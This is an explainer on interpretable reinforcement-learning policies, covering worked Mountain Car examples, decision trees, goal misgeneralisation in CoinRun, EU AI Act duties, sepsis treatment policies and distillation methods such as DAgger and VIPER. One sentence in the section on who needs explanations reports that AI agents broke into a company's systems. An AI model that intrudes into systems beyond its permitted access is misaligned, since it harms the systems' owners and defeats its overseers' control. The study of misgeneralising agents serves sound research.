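# Explainable and interpretable reinforcement-learning policies

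## What a policy is and what it means to read one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, picks an action, and then receives a numerical score for the result and a description of the new situation. Training adjusts the agent's rule for picking actions, called its policy, to increase the total score. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to backgammon, Go, robots and energy storage. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that uses numbers set during training, and a person who reads those numbers finds nothing that looks like a rule.

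Explainable reinforcement learning tries to address this problem. Some researchers build policies that people can read, while others keep the network as the policy and produce explanations of what it does. The field has grown quickly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreement on how to classify them.

### The vocabulary, and a car in a valley

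Mountain Car is a standard exercise that goes back to Andrew Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis, and it is small enough to work through on paper. Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, describes it in full on its *Mountain Car* page. A car starts near the bottom of a valley, and a flag stands on the hill to the right, at position 0.5. Positions run from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocities from −0.07 to 0.07, where negative velocity means leftward motion. A push changes the velocity by 0.001 per step. Gravity can change it by up to 0.0025, so on the steep part of the hill the car loses speed even at full push. It has to back up the left slope first to gain enough speed to reach the flag.

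| Term | Notation | In Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| State | s | the car's position and velocity |
| Action | a | push left, no push, or push right |
| Reward | r(s, a) | −1 for every step, whatever the action |
| Return | G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | with γ = 1, minus the number of steps taken |
| Policy | π(s) = a | a rule from position and velocity to a push |
| Value function | V^π(s) = expected G from s, following π | minus the steps still to come |
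| Q-value | Q^π(s, a) = expected G from s, taking a first and then following π | the same count, with the first push fixed |

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Some policies give each action a probability, written π(a | s), instead of the single choice in the table. The formal setting is a Markov decision process, which also includes a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. An agent that had the best policy's Q-values would only need to take the action with the largest one in each state. The choice hardly matters in a state where the Q-values are close together, but a mistake greatly reduces the expected return where they are far apart.

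### A policy in three lines

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete policy for Mountain Car. With x for position and v for velocity, it computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

```
push left   =  0.969·x − 30.830·v + 0.575
no push     = −0.205·x + 22.592·v − 0.630
push right  = −0.763·x +  8.237·v + 0.054
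```

Take the car at position −0.5, close to the valley floor, rolling right at 0.02. The score for a right push is 0.3815 + 0.1647 + 0.054, or about 0.600. The other scores take as little work:

| Position | Velocity | Push left | No push | Push right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.02 | −0.526 | −0.076 | 0.600 | right |
| −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.707 | −0.979 | 0.271 | left |
| 0.2 | +0.05 | −0.773 | 0.459 | 0.313 | none |

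The first two rows differ only in the direction of travel, and the policy pushes in that direction in both. Near the valley floor, the policy can be read as "push the way you are already moving", which is how a child gets a swing going.

The three lines also show exactly where the slogan is slightly wrong. Setting the left and right scores equal gives the border between the two pushes, and the left score is higher when v is below 0.0443·x + 0.0133. At position −0.5 the border is at a velocity of −0.009, so a car moving left more slowly than that still gets a push to the right. The slogan also leaves out the case in the third row of the table, where a car already climbing the right-hand hill at speed gets no push.

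Kohler and colleagues fitted such policies to the choices of trained networks, so only the order of the scores matters, and the scores are not Q-values.

### Why a network resists the same treatment

A neural network also turns a state into scores, so in principle a person could do the same calculation by hand. Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, trained one to swing a simulated arm made of linked rods. It has two hidden layers of 64 units and 5,699 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. Calculating the action for a single state takes more than 5,000 multiplications, perhaps two working days with a calculator.

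Interpreting the network is a bigger problem than the labour of calculating its output. In the three-line policy, a reader can say what every number does. For example, −30.830 sets how strongly rightward speed counts against a left push. In the network, each hidden unit combines all the inputs, the next layer combines the results, and these intermediate values have no names. A reader who finishes the calculation for one state also learns little about a neighbouring state, because a small change in input can switch units on or off.

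Policies that don't use neural networks can also be opaque. Dhebar and colleagues count tile encoding, which lays overlapping grids over the possible states and stores a number for each cell, as a black box too. Each number is easy to look up, but a long table of them does not show a reader what the agent will do.

### Decision trees, and two ways of being easy to follow

The readable form that researchers reach for most often is the decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. The smallest useful one for Mountain Car has three nodes, one test and two leaves:

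```
Is the velocity below 0?
├─ yes → push left
└─ no  → push right
```

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained a larger tree for a version of the task in which the agent also chooses how hard to push (*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*). The tree's main rule is the one above, and the car's position mostly sets the strength of the push.

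An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time against a threshold. The border in the three-line policy slopes because it depends on position and velocity together, so an ordinary tree can only approximate it as a staircase, using many tests. An oblique tree tests weighted sums of features, so it can represent the same border with a single test, but that test is harder to put into words.

To define what makes any of these forms readable, most papers in this field use Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), an essay mainly about models that predict labels. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the output. For trees, he distinguishes the work needed to compute a single output from the size of the whole model.

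In a deep tree, following the choice of one action is much easier than checking the whole policy. Each extra level adds at most one test to the path from the root to a leaf, but can double the number of leaves. Among the trees that Marton and colleagues copied from trained networks, those limited to five levels of tests averaged 60.3 nodes and those limited to eight averaged 291.6. The three extra levels therefore added at most three tests per action but made the trees nearly five times as large. A driver who wants to know what the larger tree is doing now has to follow at most eight tests, but an inspector who has to make sure it never chooses a bad action must read almost 300 nodes and keep track of which combinations of tests lead to each. Authors who want the whole tree to be checkable limit its depth in advance, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does with its standard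 decision trees.

A score-based policy like the one for Mountain Car uses all its numbers in every decision, so a reader cannot skip any of them. Seaquest, an Atari game, has 180 state features and 18 actions in the version that Kohler and colleagues use. A policy of the same type for Seaquest would be linear but unreadable, because it would need 18 lines and 3,258 numbers. Lipton concludes more generally that no family of models is inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network can be easier to follow than a deep tree. Kohler and colleagues make his two senses measurable by computer, using running time for the first and file size for the second.

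Simulatability is still a fairly weak requirement. One of the rules that Dhebar and colleagues found for Mountain Car tests whether |0.96 − 0.63/x² + 0.28/v − 0.22xv| is at most 0.36, with x and v rescaled to lie between 1 and 2. Anyone can evaluate that in a minute, but hardly anyone will see from it that the car should rock back and forth. Lipton uses a separate term, decomposability, for the requirement that each part of a model make sense by itself, and the rule doesn't meet it. Dhebar and colleagues claim only that their policies are "relatively" interpretable, which seems right.

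### Readable policies and explained ones

An interpretable policy is one that a person can understand by reading the policy itself, which surveys often call intrinsic interpretability. A post hoc explanation is produced after training, for a policy that stays opaque. *TREX* (2026) makes this distinction in the usual way and combines it with a second one, between global explanations of the policy's overall behaviour and local explanations of particular decisions. Saulières adds an intermediate category for explanations of several consecutive steps.

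For the three-line policy, the local account is a row in the table of scores, and the global account is the formula for the border. A readable policy supplies both, so it is defensible to classify it under either. Saulières classifies interpretable policies as explanations of the whole policy, reasoning that the account of any one action follows from the policy's form. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) groups them with the methods that explain single actions.

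Post hoc explanation keeps a high-performing network unchanged and explains its behaviour separately, so performance doesn't suffer, but the explanation may be false. Lipton describes a system in which one model learns to play a game and a second model learns from human players' explanations to produce sentences about the play. Those sentences can sound right and have little to do with how the first model chose its action. Milani and colleagues warn that such rationalisations can increase people's trust without giving them any reason for it.

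A tree copied from a network can fall on either side of the line. If the engineers throw the network away and let the tree drive, the tree is an interpretable policy, and what people read is what acts. If the network keeps driving and the tree hangs on the wall, the tree is a post hoc explanation, and it is wrong wherever the two disagree. (The tree's file is the same in both cases.)

This is why fidelity and return need separate measurements. Fidelity is how often the copy picks the same action as the original policy. Return is how well the copy does when it acts by itself. The three-node tree and the three-line policy disagree on a little under a quarter, by area, of the possible combinations of position and velocity left of the flag. The tree is a mediocre description of the three-line policy, but its rule is fine for getting up the hill, since pushing with the motion builds up speed from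 swing to swing.

Dhebar and colleagues found the same split in their experiments. Their Mountain Car rules disagreed with the original policy in about 8.1% of states but still reached the flag in 99.8% of episodes. Much of the disagreement fell in a region where the original policy's choices followed no clear pattern and the exact push apparently did not matter much. In Lunar Lander, a harder task in which the agent fires engines to land a craft, higher agreement even accompanied worse performance. Rule sets fitted to states as they came up in play matched the network in 81.7% of test states and completed 48% of episodes. Rule sets fitted to a sample with about equal numbers of states for each action matched it in only 71.5% of test states but completed 93% of episodes. Percentage agreement counts all disagreements equally, even though a copy can perform well with many harmless ones but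 very few serious ones.

### What the push was for

Most of these ideas come from research on models that attach a label to an input. For part of the literature, Milani and colleagues describe policies in the same terms, with the state as the input and the action as the label. But unlike a label, an action often can't be judged right or wrong immediately.

For the earlier car at −0.5, rolling left at 0.02, the left score minus the right score is 1.732·x − 39.067·v + 0.521 = −0.866 + 0.781 + 0.521 = 0.436. The result is positive, so the policy pushes left. If the car were standing still, the 0.781 would drop out and the result would be −0.345, so the policy would push right. This calculation gives a complete and exact answer to which input mattered, since the car's velocity changed the push from right to left.

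It does not help someone who asks why the car is driving away from the flag. The immediate reward does not help either, because it is −1 for all three actions. A left push helps only many steps later, when the car has climbed the left slope, turned, and come through the valley fast enough to get up the other side. The Q-values reflect this benefit, because the better push leaves fewer steps to go, but a Q-value is a single number and does not show the route. Milani and colleagues therefore treat the features behind a single action, the agent's objectives, and its long-run behaviour as different things to explain.

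To see the purpose of the left push, a reader has to run the policy forward, which also requires the equations for how the car moves. Gymnasium's equations put the car at position −0.521 with velocity −0.0212 after the push. The reader then computes three new scores and applies the equations again, repeating until the car reaches the flag or the episode ends at the 200-step limit. Kohler and colleagues suggest that this repeated reading may be a key difference between interpretability in reinforcement learning and in ordinary prediction. It is possible in Mountain Car because two short equations fully describe the car's motion. Without such equations, a person can know every line of a policy and still be unable to predict what will happen when it runs.

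## Why a high score is not enough

An engineer can measure how well a policy performs without inspecting it by running it for a few thousand episodes and averaging the return. That average covers only the situations that came up in those episodes. Two policies can act alike in all those situations and earn the same return, yet follow different rules.

Let R be the reward the designers intend, and R′ another reward that gives the same total as R in every training episode. A policy that is best for R′ in training is also best for R, so the training return cannot show which reward its behaviour fits. The difference appears only when the environment changes so that R and R′ give different totals. If the policy stays competent after the change but earns little under R because its behaviour fits R′ instead, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralisation.

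### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. A program can generate as many new levels as needed, but it always puts the coin at the far right.

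Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. When they then put the coin in random places within the agent's reach, the agent still dodged the monsters but generally went straight past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the goal behind that behaviour was moving right or reaching the wall. Their method trains the policy using a critic, a second network output that estimates future return. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.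 An analyst who relied on the critic to explain the agent would have wrongly concluded that its goal was to reach the wall.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a script that only moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. The agent would also hop against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it, even though its score alone would suggest a mediocre coin collector.

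Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralisation dropped sharply once just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. Those levels barely change the average score. Suppose one policy always gets the coin and another only runs to the right, collecting a moved coin 59% of the time. With 2% of coins moved, their average returns differ by 10 × 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.08 points out of 10. Training over millions of steps can make use of this gap, but an engineer comparing the two scores would probably take it for noise.

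For this reason, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training a policy to minimise its worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible return in an environment and the return the policy gets there. In the example, regret is about 4 points on a level with a moved coin, however rare such levels are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation remains possible when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than training on randomly varied environments, though they did not always find a policy that minimises the worst expected regret. They also need a level generator that can move the coin.

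The amount of variety needed depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the CoinRun result and reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a much larger region before the agent stopped heading for the corner where the cheese used to be.

It is also hard to guess which shortcut an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects and found the opposite tendency, to favour shape over colour. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score per object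 predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Some of the preferences came from an earlier stage of training with a different goal, and these can't be detected from the return at the end of training.

A readable policy could have exposed the CoinRun shortcut before anyone moved a coin, provided that the coin's position was among the inputs it could use. A reader would have seen that no rule mentioned it. ("Giving the rules inputs that people can name" describes a Pong agent that watches the wrong paddle.)

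### Who needs to see inside

Developers want to find and fix faults. They can accept a partial or even doubtful explanation because they can test it, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the evaluation group METR then had to reconstruct why.

A proof of safety must cover every state the policy could encounter, so it requires the exact policy that will run and a model of the environment. A proof about a copy of the policy does not carry over to states where the copy and the original differ. But the policy need not be easy to read, since a computer does the checking ("Proving properties of a readable policy and repairing it by hand").

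A person affected by a decision usually wants to know the grounds for that particular decision and whether to contest it. *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) defines accountability as the existence of a supportive basis for a decision, which its method seeks in past cases. For each possible action, the method represents the current case as a weighted mixture of recorded cases and averages their outcomes with the same weights. It discards actions for which no mixture comes close enough to the current case, then picks the remaining action with the best estimate. A patient could in principle see which earlier patients the choice rests on. The weak point is that similarity is measured in a learned representation, typically the last layer of a neural network, so the patient can't see why those cases count as similar.

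Operators have to decide, often within minutes, whether to follow a recommendation or override it. To have calibrated trust, meaning that they rely on the system where it is good and not where it is bad, they need its error rate in similar cases and a list of what it leaves out. The full decision rule may help them less. A verification program can check a tree of 300 nodes, but the tree is too large for a nurse on a night shift to use. A short sentence would suit the nurse better, but it can't be used to prove that the policy is safe.

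### What European law requires

The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act cover some of the same groups. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it, called deployers, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, guarding against over-reliance, and overriding or stopping it.

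Article 86 lets affected people demand an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in hiring and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

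None of the three articles requires a readable model. A provider can keep a neural network as the policy if its documentation, controls and explanations are adequate.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Even then, it may not help hospital patients much, because software that recommends drug doses would normally come under the Act as a medical device and not through Annex III.

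### Rudin's argument and the medical reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to laws of this type. She complained that the EU's earlier data protection regulation left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

Her central argument is that every explanation of an opaque model is wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. If an explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, the user does not know which tenth. Matching the model's outputs is also not enough, because the explanation can use different features. For example, a simple copy of a model that predicts re-arrest might use race, which is correlated with age and criminal record, even though the original uses only those two.

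Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to weigh it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. "What readability costs in performance" discusses how often interpretable models do perform equally well, but Rudin's own claim is mostly about structured data with meaningful features.

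The strongest opposition to requiring explanations comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer returns, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. On this view, doctors should trust a treatment because it has passed a careful test, and a hospital that picks a less accurate system because it is interpretable will harm patients.

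Critics have called the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones, and that a system can't save patients if doctors ignore it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes a middle position, arguing that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

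Experience with sepsis alarms supports the case for judging models by testing them. Sepsis is the body's dangerous overreaction to infection, and several hospital systems try to detect it early. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reviews two of them. One is TREWS, a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. In a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on its alerts within three hours than when nobody addressed them, though the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. The other, the Epic Sepsis Model, was already in wide use when independent researchers tested it and found, without having to read the model, that it caught only 33% of cases and that 12% of its alarms were correct.

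### Sepsis treatment as a test case

A treatment policy is much harder to test than an alarm, because it changes what happens to the patient, while an alarm's prediction can be checked against what happens later. Septic shock is the most severe form of sepsis, and more than 40% of hospital patients with it die. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids against vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure.

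The best-known learned policy for this problem is the AI Clinician. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 groups of similar conditions, and suggests a dose of fluid and of vasopressor. Anyone can look up a group's entry in a table, but a clustering algorithm formed the groups, so a doctor has no ready description of what the conditions in a group have in common.

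Rudin's condition about data largely holds here, since vital signs and laboratory values are structured and doctors know what they mean. Her objection to explanations gets stronger when decisions come in sequence. If an explanation matches the policy in 90% of decisions and the mismatches are independent, it matches all eighteen decisions of a three-day stay for only 15% of patients (0.9¹⁸). Some of the mismatches will be harmless, as they were in Mountain Car, but the doctor can't tell which.

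Her proposed mandate is harder to apply because it assumes that someone can measure whether two models perform equally well. The opposing argument needs the same measurement. Researchers cannot test an unproven policy on patients as they would in CoinRun, so they estimate its effect from records of what doctors did. The most direct way is to study patients who happened to get the treatment the policy recommends. If the policy and the doctors agree on 70% of doses, then by the same multiplication, about 0.16% of three-day patients got the recommended treatment throughout, or roughly 28 of 17,083. Statistical methods can also use partial matches, but they require further assumptions.

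Early studies relied on weaker evidence. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes one that plotted deaths against the gap between recommended and actual doses, and found the fewest deaths where the two matched. The same pattern could appear if the sickest patients get unusual doses and die of their illness. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) say in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* that earlier work in the field often used strategies that risk overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluation.

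Records from more hospitals have not removed the difficulty. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. The study used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals, but the model learned from only 3,608 of them, at five hospitals in California, and the rest served to check it, according to a summary of the same title from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM, 2025). According to Lesnick, the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. After statistical adjustment, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower among patients whose treatment agreed with the model. That is encouraging, but doctors chose who got the drug, possibly for reasons the records don't contain. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation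 for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a later study of steroid doses, also relies on past records.

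The argument that tested reliability can replace readability is sound for a policy that has been through a controlled trial, but for sepsis treatment the studies above offer only retrospective estimates. Until there is a trial, reading the policy is one of the few ways to catch a gross error. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. The prediction was correct under normal care, but a treatment policy that withheld the extra care on that basis would kill people. A doctor who read in the policy that asthma made a case less urgent would object at once.

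Where experts disagree about the right dose, a doctor reading a policy can recognise an absurd rule but cannot tell which of two sensible rules saves more lives. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) works within this limit by starting from current practice. It fits decision trees to doctors' treatment choices for 11,482 sepsis patients and derives candidate policies from those trees. These policies start close to treatments that the records cover, which should make estimates of their performance less fragile, and doctors can see where a candidate departs from what they already do.

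## Copying a trained network into a decision tree

Anyone who fits a tree to doctors' decisions has to work from a fixed set of records. A trained network is easier to copy, because an engineer can run it on any state and read off the action. Researchers call this kind of copying distillation, with the network as the teacher and the simpler policy as the student. The basic recipe has four steps:

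1. Train a network by reinforcement learning until its return is high.
2. Run the network in the environment and record the states it visits.
3. Label each state with the action the network chooses there.
4. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label from the state.

The fourth step is ordinary classification, and the usual program for it is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all the states in one group and tries every threshold on every feature to find the test that splits them into the two most uniform groups. A common measure is the Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each action. For example, a group of ten Mountain Car states, five labelled "left" and five "right", has an impurity of 0.5. If a test on velocity splits them into one group with four "left" and one "right" and another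 with the reverse, each group has an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. If a test on position splits them three to two and two to three, each group has an impurity of 0.48, so CART picks velocity. It repeats the search inside each group until the groups are pure or the tree reaches a size limit, and each leaf gets the most common action among its states. CART never revises an earlier test, so its tree isn't always the smallest or the best for the data.

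Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, justify training a network first, instead of training a tree directly, with an idea from earlier work on compressing models. The idea is that networks do better than simpler models mainly because they are easier to train, and that a simpler model could often represent an equally good solution if someone could find it.

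### Why plain copying fails

Researchers call this four-step procedure behaviour cloning, and its weak point is the second step. A good network visits only the states that good play leads to, so the training data contain no others. Eventually the student makes a small mistake and reaches a state unlike any in the data. Its next action is little better than a guess, so errors accumulate.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) demonstrated this in two video games in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, using linear students instead of trees. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The data therefore had no examples of Mario standing against an obstacle, and the student often got stuck there. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the teacher was a human who steered around a track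 floating in space. Extra demonstration laps did not reduce the student's falls, because the laps were similar and rarely showed a recovery.

Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states the teacher visits, an episode lasts T steps, and the student can lose at most one point per step. The chance that the student leaves the teacher's path is at most Tε, and it can then lose up to T points. The expected loss is therefore at most T²ε. With 99.9% agreement and 200 steps, this bound is 200² × 0.001 = 40 points. If each error lost one point and had no further effect, the expected loss would be 0.2 points. The larger figure is a worst case, but Ross and Bagnell had already constructed a problem in which the loss does grow with the square of T.

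Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first round is plain behaviour cloning. In each later round, the student acts, and the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. A new student then learns from these labelled states and the data from all earlier rounds. The data now include the student's own mistakes, with labels that show how to recover from them. After the last round, the engineer keeps the student that does best in validation. In the racing game, with one lap of data per round, the student almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

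DAgger's guarantee has the form uTε, where T is the length of the episode. Here ε is the student's disagreement with the teacher on the states that the student itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

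Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that cloning a deterministic teacher can also keep the loss proportional to T if the training objective is the logarithmic loss. They showed too that methods like DAgger can't improve on this without further assumptions. But their main analysis assumes that the student's class of policies contains the teacher. A tree small enough to read can rarely reproduce a network exactly, so there is still a case for DAgger here.

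### VIPER: pricing the mistakes

A small tree will disagree with the network somewhere, so it matters where. DAgger treats all disagreements as equally bad, and Bastani and colleagues found that it grows much larger trees than necessary. Their method, VIPER, uses the teacher's Q-values to give each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

Both values assume that the teacher makes all later choices, so the difference is the cost of the worst single mistake in that state. It is large in critical states. VIPER works in rounds:

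1. Run the current tree for several episodes and record the states. The first round uses the network itself.
2. Label each state with the network's action.
3. Add the labelled states to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new dataset from this pool, picking each state with a probability proportional to w(s).
5. Fit a tree to the new dataset with CART.

After the last round, VIPER evaluates all the trees and returns the best one. CART needs no changes, because a state drawn ten times counts ten times when CART compares possible splits.

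Suppose an episode passes once through each of 100 states, with two actions available in each. A wrong action lowers the return by 0.1 in 99 of the states and by 10 in the remaining one. The weights add up to 99 × 0.1 + 10 = 19.9, so the critical state makes up about half (10/19.9) of the new dataset.

| Tree | Agreement with the teacher | Return lost | Agreement after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
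| Wrong only in the critical state | 99% | 10 | 49.7% |
| Wrong in 50 harmless states | 50% | 5 | 74.9% |

Judged by plain agreement, the tree that loses twice as much looks far better. Resampling reverses the order.

The weight is fairly crude when there are more than two actions. Suppose one action would crash a lander and another is almost as good as the teacher's choice. The state gets a high weight because of the possible crash, and CART may use nodes to separate two actions that are both fine.

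VIPER also needs Q-values, which many teachers don't supply. Policy-gradient methods, for example, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. For these methods, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability as its Q-value, a substitution that comes from a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses a teacher trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, and weights each state by the gap between the network's two highest action scores. This gap measures how strongly the network favours an action, which is not quite the same as how much the choice affects future reward.

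### What the guarantee covers

In any state s, the loss from the student's action is V(s) − Q(s, student's action), with both values taken from the teacher. Bastani and colleagues first prove that the expected sum of these losses over the student's own episodes exactly equals the return the student loses compared with the teacher.

They then bound the loss for Q-DAgger, a general version of the method, by T times the average weighted error, plus a remainder that hardly grows with T. DAgger's bound can be much looser because it counts every disagreement as a loss of u, the largest loss a disagreement can cause in any state. In the worked example, T is 100 and u is 10. For the tree that is wrong in 50 harmless states, DAgger's formula allows a loss of 10 × 100 × 0.5 = 500, while the weighted formula gives the true loss, 100 × 0.05 = 5. The two formulas give the same result, 10, only for the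 tree that is wrong in the critical state.

Bastani and colleagues also construct a corridor in which agreement with the teacher is misleading. The teacher walks left and takes a turning just before the end, for a reward of T. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the turning, so it earns nothing. A student that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere, but the reward it earns at the other end is less than one point below the teacher's.

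None of this theory strictly covers decision trees. The proof assumes a convex training loss, which has no misleading local minima, and the loss for trees is not convex. Bastani and colleagues call their use of CART a heuristic, so the evidence for VIPER is experimental.

### How small the trees turned out

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
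| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

In cart-pole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright, and a three-node tree with a single test is enough for a perfect score. The experiment also supports the idea that training is the hard part. Fitted Q iteration, which trains a tree policy without a teacher, reached a return of only 104.3 after 200,000 episodes.

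In Atari Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and 21 is a perfect score. The teacher worked from screen images, while the tree got the position and velocity of the ball and the position and motion of its own paddle. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten episodes each. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER. For a score of 20, VIPER needed only 127 nodes, about a sixth of what it needed for 21, while DAgger needed 3,459. Someone who wanted to read the policy would probably accept the lower score to get the smaller tree. For a score of 0, which means a draw, VIPER needed 31 nodes and DAgger 127. VIPER's advantage is large at high scores, but tree sizes were compared only on Pong.

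Half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner, and each leaf of its tree holds numbers for the motors. The tree keeps 96% of the network's return, but it has almost 4,900 leaves, too many to be readable. It has more nodes than the arm-swinging network of Dhebar and colleagues had adjustable numbers. Even the Pong tree, with 769 nodes, would be too large for most people to check as a whole. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted policies that a computer can verify, which is a different requirement from readability ("Proving properties of a readable policy and repairing it by hand").

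VIPER has done less well in later tests. In *DiPRL* (2026), its trees matched a PPO teacher on cart-pole and did well on Mountain Car, but on Lunar Lander they averaged 164 against the teacher's 283. In DoorKey, a grid world with a locked door, they scored 0.55 against 0.97. A PPO teacher supplies no Q-values, so the weights had to come from another source, which may explain some of the shortfall.

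One response is to let the student be more complicated. MoËT trains several trees for different regions of the state space and combines them, and Saulières reports that it beats VIPER on both fidelity and reward. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, thought the improvement too small to justify a policy that is harder to read. ("What readability costs in performance" covers pruning and a comparison of imitation methods across 40,000 policies by Kohler and colleagues.)

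### Several trees that have to cooperate

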